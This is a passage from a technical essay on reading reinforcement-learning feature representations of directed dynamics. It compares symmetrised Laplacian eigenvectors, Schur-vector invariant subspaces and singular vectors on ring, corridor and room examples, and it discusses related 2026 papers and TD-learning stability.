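Johns and Mahadevan tested Chung's Laplacian against the undirected graph on a similar problem, a grid of two rooms connected by one-way doors. According to Mahadevan and colleagues, the directed version did significantly better for certain goal locations, such as near one of the doors. It also appeared to help in some continuous tasks, including the inverted pendulum, where the agent must balance a pole.

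The advantage near the doors makes sense because values change abruptly there. An agent that has just passed through a one-way door may have to walk all the way round to get back to a goal one step behind it. The undirected graph treats the two sides as ordinary neighbours, while Chung's Laplacian gives the link less weight and lets the features differ more across it. The weight depends on how often the agent crosses the link, and Johns and Mahadevan analyse this effect of the stationary distribution on the smoothness of the features. States that the agent rarely visits add little to the average, so features can change sharply there with almost no penalty.

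However, both operators in this comparison are symmetric. The experiment therefore supports weighting links by their real traffic, but it does not show that a symmetric operator is better than one that keeps direction.

### A loss in which direction cancels

An agent with many states cannot compute L explicitly, but a neural network can learn its eigenvectors from pairs of consecutive states. The usual loss is the expected squared change of a feature f over one step, E[(f(s) − f(s'))²], where s comes from the stationary distribution and s' from P. Expanding the square gives

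E[f(s)²] + E[f(s')²] − 2E[f(s)f(s')].

The next state s' also follows the stationary distribution, so each of the first two terms equals f^T D f. The last expectation is f^T DP f. This is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, f^T P^T D f, which is f^T DP* f. Averaging the two forms gives

E[(f(s) − f(s'))²] = 2f^T D f − f^T D(P + P*)f = 2f^T DL f.

The derivation assumes stationarity but not reversibility. If we played the agent's whole history backwards, the loss would be the same. So a network trained with this loss learns the eigenvectors of L even when the environment is strongly directed, whether or not its designers meant to symmetrise the dynamics.

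Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026) derive this identity for general state spaces in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. The last line of their proof loses a factor of two, which does not affect the minimiser. They trace the method to Koren, who used it in 2003 to draw graphs, hence the name "graph-drawing objective". Wu, Tucker and Nachum brought it to reinforcement learning in 2019, with a penalty that keeps the features orthogonal.

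That version determines only the span of the features, because rotating them among themselves leaves the loss unchanged. Gomez, Bowling and Machado fixed this in 2024 with the Augmented Lagrangian Laplacian Objective (ALLO). It requires each feature to be orthogonal to the earlier ones but treats the earlier ones as constants, so each constraint adjusts only the later feature. The individual eigenvectors are then the only stable solution, and the multipliers that enforce the constraints give the eigenvalues.

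Giorgi and colleagues also correct some formulas in this literature. Wu and colleagues defined their Laplacian in a function space whose inner product is already weighted by d, and later papers copied it as if it were an ordinary matrix. Gomez and colleagues wrote I − (P + P^T)/2, using the transpose instead of the time reversal P*. This is a Laplacian only if the stationary distribution is uniform. On the 100-state line with a 0.52 chance of stepping right, the first row of (P + P^T)/2 sums to 0.98 and the last to 1.02. Touati and colleagues made a related mistake. Neither mistake affected the main results, since the loss finds the right eigenvectors regardless of the printed formula, and Gomez and colleagues give a correct version in their appendix. But an interpreter who computes a reference matrix to compare with a network's features should use P*.

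### How well symmetrised features fit directed values

Giorgi and colleagues also prove how well the features of L can fit a value function when P is not symmetric. They work with average reward instead of discounting. If r̄ is the reward minus its long-run average, the value function v satisfies v = r̄ + Pv and averages zero under d. Suppose a network learns k features whose total loss f^T DL f exceeds the minimum by less than ε, and let v̂ be the best fit to v with those features. Then

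‖v − v̂‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖/√(λ₂λₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖√(2ε/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)),

where ‖·‖ weights each state by d. The first term is the cost of using only k features, and the second is the cost of learning them imperfectly.

The bound's first term has a short proof. Let the roughness of v be v^T DL v. The antisymmetric part of D(I − P) contributes nothing to a quadratic form, so the roughness equals v^T D(I − P)v = v^T D r̄, which is at most ‖v‖‖r̄‖. Since v averages zero, its roughness is also at least λ₂‖v‖². Hence ‖v‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖/λ₂, and the roughness is at most ‖r̄‖²/λ₂. The part of v outside the first k eigenvectors is no rougher than v, and its roughness is at least λₖ₊₁ times its squared length, so the squared error is at most ‖r̄‖²/(λ₂λₖ₊₁).

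This partly answers Johns and Mahadevan's worry. A directed value function can jump between neighbours, but the reward and the connectivity of the graph limit its average roughness over the steps the agent takes. The same argument works for a discounted critic if 1 − γ + γλ replaces each λ. However, a directed chain may need more features for the same guarantee, because the truncation error for a reversible chain is at most ‖r̄‖/λₖ₊₁, which is √(λ₂/λₖ₊₁) times the general bound.

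The second term grows without limit as λₖ and λₖ₊₁ approach each other. If they are equal, the loss does not determine which eigenvectors to include, and Giorgi and colleagues give a weaker guarantee based on the last clear gap between eigenvalues. Symmetric layouts often have such ties. On a ring, nearly all eigenvalues come in equal pairs, and an even k splits a pair.

Their simulations use a 15 by 15 grid with 1 to 50 walls, placed at random with 5 seeds, and 20 features. The agent takes uniformly random actions and receives +1 for reaching the goal in the bottom-right corner and −1 for every other step. Adding walls lowers λ₂ and raises the error, for both exact and learned eigenvectors. In another test, a random jump to any state replaces the normal move with probability η. With no jumps, λ₂ is 0.0109, and the error is 0.172 with exact eigenvectors and 1.81 with learned ones. At η =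 0.5, λ₂ is 0.506 and the errors are 0.041 and 0.066. The learning error can therefore be much larger than the truncation error, at least in a poorly connected environment.

These results support the link between connectivity and error, but they hardly test directed dynamics. Giorgi and colleagues note that deterministic environments with uniform policies satisfy the usual symmetry assumption. Walls block movement both ways, and a jump to a uniformly random state is as likely as its reverse. The only directed element is the reset, which sends the agent from the goal to a random state, yet the λ₂ of 0.0109 equals (1 − cos(π/15))/2, the value for an undirected walk on an empty 15 by 15 grid with no reset. The experiments include no one-way doors, ledges or trained policies, all of which the theorem covers.

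### The ring and the corridor

On the ring, the time reversal of a walk that steps clockwise with probability p steps clockwise with probability 1 − p. Their average steps each way with probability 1/2, so R has eigenvalues cos θ for every p. R has the same wave eigenvectors as P, so an interpreter loses none of the features, but R leaves out the rotation. At p = 1, a pattern circles the ring without fading under P, while under R on 12 states even the slowest-fading non-constant pattern shrinks by 13% per step.

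The learned features can also depend on how training pairs are chosen. Recent systems often take s' to be a random number of steps k after s, with probability proportional to γ^(k−1). The loss then symmetrises (1 − γ)PM, where M is the successor representation. This leaves the eigenvectors of a reversible chain unchanged but can change those of a directed one, so two networks trained on the same environment with different gaps may learn different features. On the 12-state ring with γ = 0.9, the waves stay the same, but the eigenvalue of the slowest pair is 0.39 at p = 1/2 and −0.01 at p = 1. The eigenvalue depends on how strongly the agent favours one direction, but not on which direction it favours.

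In a corridor, how the loss treats resets matters more than the direction of travel. Suppose an agent walks from the start, state 1, to the goal, state 20, and is then reset to state 1. If the loss counts the reset as a step, R is the unbiased walk on a ring. The goal and the start are then neighbours, so every smooth feature has similar values at both. If the loss uses only pairs from within an episode and keeps the features orthogonal over all 20 states, the features are waves on a line, with the goal and the start at opposite ends.

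The table shows how well the five smoothest features fit the corridor's value function, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in state 20, where the episode ends.

| Pairs used in the loss | Fitted value at the goal (true value 1) | Fitted value at the start (true value 0.14) | Variance of the values missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets counted as steps | 0.64 | 0.46 | 24% |
| Pairs within episodes only | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.5% |

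In the first row, the fit gives the start of the corridor almost three-quarters of the goal's value. The same five waves miss only 13% for an unbiased walk on a 20-state ring, so direction adds to the error. In the second row, the agent still moves strictly one way, but the symmetrised features fit almost perfectly because the values rise steadily along the line. The smoothness argument can therefore hold for completely irreversible behaviour, provided that the graph does not join states with unrelated values.

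### Planning and Atari agents in 2026

*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) uses these features to plan routes to a goal from a fixed dataset. Its method, ALPS, learns the features with ALLO and divides each one by √λ. Qiu and Hancock described this rescaling in 2007 as the commute embedding. Wang and colleagues proposed it for reinforcement learning in 2022 because distances between unscaled features do not match how easily an agent can get from one state to another. With all the eigenvectors included and equal visits to every state, unscaled features put every pair of states at the same distance. After rescaling, the squared distance approximates the commute time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to go from one state to the other and back.

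A commute time is symmetric by definition, so it cannot show that the outward trip is short and the return long. On a directed chain, the rescaled features of L also give the wrong round trip. On the 12-state ring, they give 22 steps for two neighbours and 72 for two opposite states, whatever p is. At p = 1, the true round trip is 12 steps for every pair, and a trip between neighbours takes 1 step in one direction and 11 in the other. A matrix inequality that Giorgi and colleagues use in their proof implies that the full set of rescaled features never gives a round trip shorter than the true one.

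ALPS groups the states into clusters by their rescaled features, links two clusters if the data contain transitions between them in either direction, and finds the shortest path through the clusters. It drops rare links but has no rule for one-way links, so if the agent could move from one cluster to another but not back, the plan might still include the reverse move. Direction enters through a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and through a learned policy that proposes actions. Shehmar and colleagues report that ALPS beats commonly used model-free methods on selected tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals from offline data. In one of their environments, a point moves through a maze and can usually retrace its steps, so ignoring direction should do little harm there.

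Atari games are a harder test, because keys disappear when the player collects them and falls can be fatal. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns Laplacian features from the screen while it plays. Wayfarer learns one option to increase each feature and another to decrease it, and a main network chooses between these options and ordinary actions.

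On ten games chosen for their difficulty, Wayfarer outperformed two established agents that also learn from a single stream of play, and it roughly matched DreamerV3, which collects data from several copies of the game. Wayfarer's median score was 0.69 of the human reference score. In a shorter ablation, the options raised the median 2.51-fold and the mean 1.21-fold. In *Private Eye*, a single option learned to fetch a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach with ordinary actions.

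Lintunen and Machado define the Laplacian through any function that turns P into a symmetric matrix, and they describe no special treatment of one-way transitions. They do cut the training pairs at episode boundaries, so the end of a game is not joined to its beginning. But a game that moves the character back after a lost life creates the same kind of jump within an episode.

Wayfarer can succeed anyway because its features only set the goals. It learns to reach them by Q-learning on the transitions that actually occurred, so if a feature rises on the far side of a one-way drop, the option learns whether it can get there. The encoder also has to predict the agent's action from an earlier and a later observation, in that order, which gives it some information about direction that the Laplacian loss does not. The scores are therefore good evidence that symmetrised features are useful to an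 agent with other components that learn direction, but weak evidence that the features describe the environment correctly.

### What an interpreter still needs

Defenders of this view can reply that a critic only has to predict values, and that the theorem and the corridor both show it can do this with undirected features. The features are only a basis, and the weights w in the critic's last layer can account for whatever direction contributes to the values. This is a good reply for a researcher who wants accurate value estimates, as long as there are enough features and the resets do not distort the graph.

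An interpreter may instead want to know, for example, whether the agent can return from a region once it has entered it. L can be the same for a ledge that the agent can only fall from and a ramp that it can only climb, and someone worried about irreversible actions needs to know which one is there. The weights help only a little, because they describe the values for one reward, and those values reveal little about passages that do not matter for that reward. The matrix in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem for one kind of one-way passage, the step into a terminal state.

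An interpreter who has the transitions in their original order can recover some of what L leaves out. For two features f and g, the averages of f(s)g(s') and g(s)f(s') are equal if the chain is reversible, so a difference between them shows a net flow. For the slowest pair of waves on the 12-state ring, scaled to unit length, the average of f(s)g(s') is 0.4 at p = 0.9 and −0.4 at p = 0.1, so its sign gives the direction of travel. But the test needs at least two features besides the constant one, because the two averages are equal for every chain if f is constant. The feature that separates two rooms therefore cannot by itself show which way the door between them opens.

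## Second view: keep the operator and read invariant subspaces

The symmetrised operator loses the direction of a door because it replaces P with a different matrix. The second view keeps P and gives up the individual eigenvectors instead. Suppose the features in Φ are closed under P, so that applying P to any weighted sum of them gives another weighted sum of them. With k features, there is then a k × k matrix B with

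PΦ = ΦB.

The expected features at the next state are ΦB, a fixed linear function of the present features, and the expected features m steps ahead are ΦB^m. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = Φb, then the value function is exactly V = Φ(I − γB)^(-1) b. This does not require P to have real or orthogonal eigenvectors, or even a full set of eigenvectors. The span of such features is an invariant subspace of P, and M has the same invariant subspaces as P.

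On the 12-state ring, the two slowest waves span an invariant subspace, and B is the rotation described earlier that shows which way the agent goes round.

### The Schur decomposition

Computing an invariant subspace through the eigenvectors works badly when they are nearly parallel and fails when some are missing. The Schur decomposition avoids both problems. In its complex form, P = UTU*, where the columns of U are orthonormal, U* is the conjugate transpose of U, and T is upper triangular with the eigenvalues of P on its diagonal. Because T has only zeros below the diagonal, its column j gives

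Pu_j = T_1j u_1 + T_2j u_2 + … + T_jj u_j.

For each j, the first j Schur vectors of P span an invariant subspace, so applying P to any of them gives a vector in their span. Each of these subspaces contains the one before it.

The real Schur form uses only real numbers, which suits a critic because its features are real. T is triangular except for a 2 × 2 block on its diagonal for each complex pair of eigenvalues, a + bi and a − bi. Every real square matrix has a real Schur form.

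The Schur vectors can also be orthonormal under a weighting of the states. Fackeldey, Sikorski and Weber (2018), in *Spectral Clustering for Non-reversible Markov Chains*, compute the Schur decomposition of D^(1/2) P D^(-1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of weights, and multiply the resulting Schur vectors by D^(-1/2). They allow any positive weights, so the method still works when the stationary distribution is zero in some states. If the chain is reversible and the weights are its stationary distribution, T is diagonal and the Schur vectors are eigenvectors of P.

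In the four-state chain from the second section, the eigenvectors for 0.555 and 0.5 are less than 7 degrees apart. If the Schur decomposition orders the eigenvalues as 1, 0.555, 0.5, 0.045, its second vector is the eigenvector for 0.555, which mainly contrasts state 1 with state 4. Its third is roughly (0.07, 0.81, −1, 0.11), which contrasts state 2 with state 3. These two Schur vectors span the same plane as the two eigenvectors but are perpendicular, so noise is much less likely to mix them up. The third is not an eigenvector, because one step of the chain turns it into half of itself plus 0.46 times the second, up to sign.

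The individual Schur vectors depend on the order of the eigenvalues. If 0.5 comes before 0.555, the second vector is (1, 0, −0.25, −1) and the third also changes. The first three vectors still span the same space, because that space depends only on which three eigenvalues come first, not on their order. An interpreter can therefore give a meaning to the subspaces. When the eigenvalue 1 comes first, the first vector is constant, and it is the only single vector that does not depend on the order of the remaining eigenvalues.

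### Orthogonal iteration

Orthogonal iteration finds a leading invariant subspace by applying P repeatedly:

1. Start with any k features.
2. Replace each feature with its expected value at the next state, which means multiplying Φ by P.
3. Make the new features orthonormal, for example by subtracting from each one its overlap with those before it and rescaling the remainder.
4. Return to step 2.

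Each round multiplies the part of a feature along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's λ, so the parts with small |λ| fade. Without step 3, every feature would approach the constant function, since 1 is the largest eigenvalue. With step 3, the span of the features converges to the invariant subspace of the k eigenvalues with the largest |λ|, if |λ_k| is greater than |λ_(k+1)|. The part outside this subspace shrinks to about |λ_(k+1)/λ_k| of its size each round. In the two-room example with one door and k = 2, this ratio is 0.629/0.795, so 20 rounds reduce that part to about 1% of its initial size.

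Training a critic can resemble this procedure. When a network learns to predict its own features at the next state, with a frozen copy of itself providing the targets, it carries out roughly one round of it each time the copy is refreshed.

### Which eigenvalues come first

Orthogonal iteration ranks eigenvalues by modulus, |λ|. Le Lan and colleagues rank them by real part when they define the leading subspace for TD learning. Frank, Sikorski and Röblitz (2022), in *Spectral clustering of Markov chain transition matrices with complex eigenvalues*, apply both rankings to a nine-state chain that Fackeldey and colleagues had also used. The agent moves around a loop within each of three three-state blocks, except that from a block's first state it moves to the first state of the next block with probability 0.1.

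The three eigenvalues with the largest modulus are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.866i, all of modulus 1. Their subspace sorts the states into the groups {1, 6, 8}, {2, 4, 9} and {3, 5, 7}, and the agent always cycles through the groups in that order. The three eigenvalues with the largest real part are 1 and 0.948 ± 0.028i. Their subspace separates the three blocks, and the agent stays in each block for a long time. Both choices are clear-cut because a gap separates the chosen eigenvalues from the rest, though the gap in modulus is smaller than the gap in real part. Yet the two subspaces have only the constant function in common.

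Which subspace matters more for values depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the multiplier 1/|1 − γλ| is 6.7 for the pair that separates the blocks and 0.61 for the pair that forms the clock. A critic with three features would normally do better with the block pair, but an interpreter who wants to know whether the agent moves in a fixed rhythm would need the clock pair.

The ring has the same problem. With 12 states and p = 0.9, the wave that flips sign at every step has eigenvalue −1, so ranking by modulus ties it with the constant function, while ranking by real part puts it last. To get the smooth features from orthogonal iteration, one can replace P with (I + P)/2, which has the same invariant subspaces but eigenvalues (1 + λ)/2. In the nine-state chain, the block pair then has modulus 0.97 and the clock pair 0.5.

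Leading real invariant subspaces also do not exist in every dimension. P acts on a real invariant subspace as the real matrix B, whose complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so the subspace contains both members of a pair or neither. On the 12-state ring, ranking eigenvalues by real part gives leading subspaces of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 12 dimensions. A critic with two features has no leading subspace to converge to, because two dimensions would include only one member of the first pair.

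The three-state ring with p = 1 is an example of that case. If the two initial features are the constant function and a function that is 1 in one state and 0 in the others, each round of orthogonal iteration moves the 1 to the previous state. The span repeats every three rounds and never converges. The features that Le Lan and colleagues trained on this ring failed to converge for the same reason.

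Software for these decompositions lets the user choose how to rank the eigenvalues. pyGPCCA ranks them by modulus unless the user asks for the real part. cmdtools ranks them by real part, warns when the requested number of vectors would split a complex-conjugate pair, and can add one more vector to avoid the split.

### Stable value learning

Parr and colleagues (2008) found that the quality of TD learning's solution on an invariant subspace depends on how well the subspace models the reward. In *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh and Bellemare (2020) asked which features keep TD learning from diverging when the training data come from a policy other than the one the critic evaluates. They treat each state-action pair as a state, which leaves the algebra unchanged.

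Let Ξ be the diagonal matrix of the frequencies of states in the data. With fixed features and a step size η, the expected TD update of the weights is

w ← w − η(Aw − Φ^T Ξ r), A = Φ^T Ξ(I − γP)Φ.

Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by I − ηA. For a small enough η, TD learning therefore converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts. The reward affects the solution but not whether TD learning converges to it.

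If the features are orthonormal under Ξ, A equals I − γΦ^T ΞPΦ, and the condition is that every eigenvalue of Φ^T ΞPΦ has a real part below 1/γ. P always meets this condition because its eigenvalues have magnitude at most 1. But Φ^T ΞPΦ applies P and then projects the result back onto the features, which can create larger eigenvalues. If the features are closed under P, the projection changes nothing, so Φ^T ΞPΦ equals B, whose eigenvalues are all eigenvalues of P. Orthonormal features that span an invariant subspace are therefore stable for any data distribution.

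The theorem requires orthonormal features, because a different basis for the same subspace can make TD learning diverge. Ghosh and Bellemare attribute Baird's well-known example of divergence to this effect. The theorem is also uninformative when the data come from the policy under evaluation, because TD learning with fixed linear features is then stable for every choice of features, so stability is no reason to expect invariant features in the critic.

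Real features are never exactly closed. Ghosh and Bellemare call features ε-invariant if the part of Pv outside the span is at most ε times as long as v, for every v in the span. If P has a full set of eigenvectors with condition number κ, orthonormal features are stable when

ε < (1 − γ)/(γκ).

For γ = 0.99 and orthogonal eigenvectors, κ is 1 and ε must be below 0.0101, so at most about 1% of any feature may leave the span in one step. For the four-state chain with stationary weights, κ is about 17 and the bound on ε falls to 0.0006. TD learning with those weights is stable for any features, so the bound can be far too strict. Ghosh and Bellemare call it quite stringent.

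They also study two alternatives to Schur vectors. One is the safe Laplacian, which uses the eigenvectors of (P + Ξ^(-1) P^T Ξ)/2, the symmetrised operator weighted by data frequencies instead of stationary ones. With these weights, its eigenvalues can exceed 1, and the method discards every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 1/γ or more. The remaining features are stable in any basis, not only an orthonormal one. However, discarding removes the top eigenvectors, and the further the data depart from the policy, the fewer value functions the remaining ones can express.

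The Krylov basis uses the reward. Its features are r, Pr, P²r and so on, the expected rewards after zero, one, two and more steps. If the next expected reward is nearly a weighted sum of the earlier ones, the span is nearly invariant. The features are usually highly correlated, so they can be unstable until they are made orthonormal.

### The four-room comparison

Ghosh and Bellemare tested these features in a grid world with four rooms, 104 states and four actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 in the top right corner, and γ is 0.99. The critic evaluates a policy that takes the best action with probability 0.9 and a random one otherwise. The data come from 50-step walks with uniformly random actions that start in the centre of the bottom left room. The error is the share of states in which the critic's best action differs from the best action under the true values.

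| Features | Stability | Error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Schur vectors of P | consistently stable | low | about ten times as much data |
| Safe Laplacian | consistently stable | high, and more features do not repair it | loses the top eigenvectors |
| Top singular vectors of M | unstable for most small numbers of features | low | instability |
| Krylov basis as it stands | much less stable than the orthonormal version | same as the orthonormal version | needs the reward |
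| Orthonormal Krylov basis | much more stable than the raw version | same as the raw version | needs the reward |

These results assume that the true P is known. To test what happens when it must be learned from samples, Ghosh and Bellemare estimated P from random transitions, assuming that any untried action leaves the agent in place, and compared the estimated subspace with the true one. The Schur subspace needed about ten times as much data as the symmetrised eigenvectors or the singular vectors. They explain that the eigenspaces of a non-symmetric matrix are more sensitive to errors in its entries. This result comes from one small grid and one policy, so the factor of ten may not carry over to other environments, although the reason for it is general.

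Fackeldey and colleagues, by contrast, describe the subspaces that Schur vectors span as insensitive to errors. Orthonormal vectors avoid the errors that nearly parallel eigenvectors add to a calculation. But small errors can still move the subspace a long way if the eigenvalues inside it are close to those outside, or if the entries of T linking the two groups are large.

Ghosh and Bellemare also trained a network with one hidden layer of 21 linear units to predict its own features at the next step. A frozen copy of the network supplied the targets and was updated every 10,000 steps, so the 100,000 training steps gave about ten rounds of orthogonal iteration. The features became approximately invariant and stable, which shows that gradient descent can find such a subspace when the loss is designed for it. However, the input was a separate indicator for each state-action pair, so the test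 did not involve images or require generalisation.

### Regions and cycles from Schur vectors

Evidence that invariant subspaces show the structure of an environment comes mostly from molecular dynamics. Researchers simulate a molecule, describe its motion as a Markov chain whose states are thousands of shapes, and look for metastable sets, which are groups of shapes that the molecule rarely leaves. PCCA+ finds these sets from the leading eigenvectors of a reversible chain. The eigenvectors are nearly constant on each set, so states in the same set have nearly the same eigenvector coordinates. PCCA+ then looks for a matrix that turns each state's coordinates into degrees of membership in the sets, which are non-negative and add up to 1.

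Any basis of the same subspace gives the same memberships. Weber and Fackeldey (2015) used this in *G-PCCA* to replace the eigenvectors with real Schur vectors, which extends the method to non-reversible chains, including those without a positive stationary distribution. In their later paper with Sikorski, the generalised method also produces a small transition matrix between the sets. Because the subspace is invariant, the m-th power of this small matrix equals the matrix the method would produce from P^m, so the small chain gives correct long-run predictions.

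When the eigenvalues are ranked by distance from 1, the method finds the three blocks of the nine-state chain. Frank and colleagues report that the small matrix gives a probability of 0.966 for staying in a block, 0.033 for moving to the next one and 0.001 for moving to the previous one, so the direction of travel is clear. When Fackeldey and colleagues symmetrised the chain before clustering it, state 3 belonged equally to two blocks, even though direct transitions between those blocks go only one way.

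Fackeldey and colleagues also built a 30-state chain from three groups of ten states that the agent visits in turn, with random noise added. They ranked the eigenvalues by distance from the unit circle to look for cycles. This recovered all three groups, and in the small matrix the probability of moving from each group to the next was about 0.85. It can also be easy to see that a ranking has failed. When Frank and colleagues raised the probability of moving between blocks in the nine-state chain from 0.1 to 0.9, the second-largest real part dropped to 0.295 and the blocks no longer formed clear clusters.

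A test on real data used recordings of people's eye movements over pictures, with about 2,000 fixations per picture. For Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, the Schur method assigned each boat its own cluster, while the symmetrised version split the front boat between two others. This evidence is weaker, since there was no correct answer to compare with and the researchers chose the number of clusters themselves. The Schur method is also the recommended way to identify initial, intermediate and terminal cell states in CellRank, a program for studying how cells develop.

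Frank and colleagues argue that Schur vectors are seldom necessary, because the real and imaginary parts of a complex eigenvector span the same plane as the corresponding Schur vectors and are faster to compute. They concede that this fails when P has too few eigenvectors, but say the case does not matter in practice because a tiny change to P restores a full set. The corridor shows that the case can matter in practice. A tiny change does give it a full set of eigenvectors, but their condition number is so large that calculations with them would greatly magnify small errors.

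More seriously, the leading subspace can miss rare events. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Cycle Detection in Non-reversible Markov Processes* (2016) studies chains that are almost reversible but go round a loop of metastable sets slightly more often in one direction than the other. Such cycles need not be dominant, so the paper proposes an optimisation method that searches for them directly.

### One-way doors and the corridor

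Unlike the symmetrised features, invariant subspaces can show which way a door opens. Suppose the two rooms have a single door that leads only from state 3 to state 4, and the agent chooses at random among the moves open to it. The second eigenvalue of P is 0.88 and its eigenvector is (1, 1, 0.76, 0, 0, 0). If the door led only the other way, the eigenvector would be (0, 0, 0, 0.76, 1, 1). In both cases, a critic whose features span the eigenvector and the constant function is flat across the room that the agent cannot leave. More generally, if the agent can never leave some set of states, the functions that are zero on that set form an invariant subspace of P.

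The 20-state corridor that ends the episode is the extreme case, since every step in it is one-way. P shifts each function one state towards the start, so for every k, the functions that are zero after state k form an invariant subspace. These are the only invariant subspaces. P's only eigenvalue is 0, so applying P k times turns every function in a k-dimensional invariant subspace to zero. Those functions must therefore be zero after state k. The space of all functions that are zero after state k also has k dimensions, so the two spaces are the same.

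All eigenvalues are equal, so the ordering problem disappears. Each Schur vector, up to sign, is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, and the vectors follow the order of the corridor. An interpreter who could find the nested subspaces would know the order of the states.

In this corridor, these features show the order of the states best but are nearly useless for predicting value. With invariant features, TD learning converges to M applied to the part of the reward inside their span, so the whole error comes from the part outside. If the reward is in state 20, the first 19 Schur vectors contain none of it, and the critic predicts zero everywhere. The first five Krylov features give the correct values in states 16 to 20, and those states account for 66% of the sum of the squared values at γ = 0.9. The five smooth symmetrised waves from the previous section, learned within episodes, missed only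 0.5% of the variance.

A tiny change in the transitions can also change the exact subspaces a lot. If the agent returns from state 20 to state 1 with a probability of one in a million, the eigenvalues are no longer equal. The first five, ranked by real part, still define a real invariant subspace, but it now contains a function that is 0 in the first four states, 1 in state 5 and 2.27 in state 6. Every function in the old subspace was zero from state 6 onward.

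After the change, the old subspace is still approximately invariant, with a leak of only 10^(-6) per step. TD learning on it is still stable because the projected matrix is the same shift as before. Ghosh and Bellemare's bound cannot confirm this stability, because with κ = 500,000 and γ = 0.9 it requires a leak below about 2 × 10^(-7). A single rare transition could disrupt a search for exactly invariant subspaces, so the practical test for an interpreter is how much of the expected next features falls outside the span of the current ones.

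## Third view: read singular vectors

One return in a million walks was enough to change the invariant subspaces of the 20-state corridor. The third view reads the singular vectors of P or M instead, which hardly move under such a change. The singular value decomposition writes any real matrix as a sum of simple pieces, here for M:

M = σ₁u₁v₁^T + σ₂u₂v₂^T + …

The singular values σᵢ are real, non-negative and in decreasing order. The left singular vectors uᵢ are orthonormal, and so are the right singular vectors vᵢ. M maps each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. Since V = Mr, the right vectors are patterns of reward and the left vectors are the patterns of value they produce. Of all reward vectors of length 1, v₁ produces the longest value vector, σ₁u₁.

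Every real matrix has a real singular value decomposition, including the corridor's nilpotent P. An error of size δ in a matrix changes each singular value by at most δ. The rare return in the corridor changes the singular values of M by less than 0.0001. The singular vectors are equally stable if their singular values are well separated. If two singular values are equal, only the plane spanned by their vectors is meaningful, as with equal eigenvalues.

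The main argument for using singular vectors in a critic is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025) use as their starting point in *Shift Before You Learn*. If we keep only the first k pieces of the sum, no matrix of rank k is closer to M than the result, and the squared error is the sum of the squared singular values we dropped. When the rewards in different states are random, independent and equally variable, the first k left singular vectors of M are the k features that fit the value function best on average. Mahadevan and Maggioni's argument for eigenvectors also concerned an unknown reward, but this one does not need reversibility. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly uses the first k left singular vectors as the features of a critic.

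The inner product can weight states by how often they occur, as it did for eigenvectors. The examples below weight all states equally unless noted otherwise.

### Shared futures and shared pasts

Multiplying each left singular vector by its singular value gives coordinates in which the distance between two states equals the distance between their rows of M, as it did for the scaled eigenvectors of a reversible chain. Two states are therefore close in these coordinates if the agent's future is similar from both. The right singular vectors, scaled in the same way, give the distances between columns of M. Column s' lists how often the agent reaches s' from each possible start, so two states are close in the right vectors' coordinates if the agent arrives in both from the same places. In a reversible chain, with states weighted by the stationary distribution, the left and right vectors coincide,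 so both group the states in the same way.

The left and right singular vectors differ when a passage runs one way. Suppose an agent on a ledge stays there with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise falls to the ground, which it never leaves. At γ = 0.9 the rows of M are (1.82, 8.18) for the ledge and (0, 10) for the ground. The distance between these rows is 2.6, because the agent soon ends up on the ground from either start. The distance between the columns is 11.9, because the agent can reach the ground from both states but the ledge only from itself. Someone who looked only at the left vectors would see the ledge and the ground as close together, although the agent can never go back up.

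*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three states in which the two groupings need different features. From states 1 and 2, the agent moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and from state 3 it moves to state 1. States 1 and 2 therefore have the same distribution over next states, while states 2 and 3 are equally likely to be reached from any given state. The singular values of P are 1, 1 and 0. The first two left singular vectors span the functions that are equal in states 1 and 2, and the first two right singular vectors span the functions that are equal in states 2 and 3. Only constant functions belong to both spans, so two features can represent the shared futures or the shared pasts but not both.

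Researchers sometimes use singular vectors but call them eigenvectors. In the Atari version of eigenoptions, Machado and colleagues let an agent act at random for 50,000 steps. At each step, they stored the network's estimate of the discounted sum of future features as a row of a matrix. They write that they use the right eigenvectors of this matrix, but it has one row per step and one column per feature, so it is not square, and they presumably mean its right singular vectors.

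### The corridor, where singular vectors give the order

Suppose a corridor has three states, and the agent walks from state 1 to state 3, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the rows of M are (1, 0.9, 0.81), (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 0, 1). P again has only one eigenvector, but the singular vectors of M form a full set:

| Singular value of M | Left vector on states 1 to 3 | Right vector on states 1 to 3 |
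|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 1, 0.85, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.85, 1 |
| 0.83 | 1, −0.49, −1.20 | 1.20, 0.49, −1 |
| 0.58 | 1, −2.16, 1.72 | 1.72, −2.16, 1 |

The top left vector falls steadily along the corridor, so an interpreter can read the order of the states from it. The left vectors are the eigenvectors of M M^T, and they are also the eigenvectors of its inverse, which is simpler:

(M M^T)^(-1) = (I − γP)^T (I − γP).

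The rows of this matrix are (1, −0.9, 0), (−0.9, 1.81, −0.9) and (0, −0.9, 1.81). The Laplacian of an undirected path through the three states, with links of weight 0.9, has rows (0.9, −0.9, 0), (−0.9, 1.8, −0.9) and (0, −0.9, 0.9). The two matrices differ only on the diagonal, by 0.1, 0.01 and 0.91. The large difference in state 3 is almost what a fourth state beyond the exit would add if every function had to be zero there. The singular vectors are therefore nearly the smooth waves of an undirected path with a value of zero just beyond the exit.

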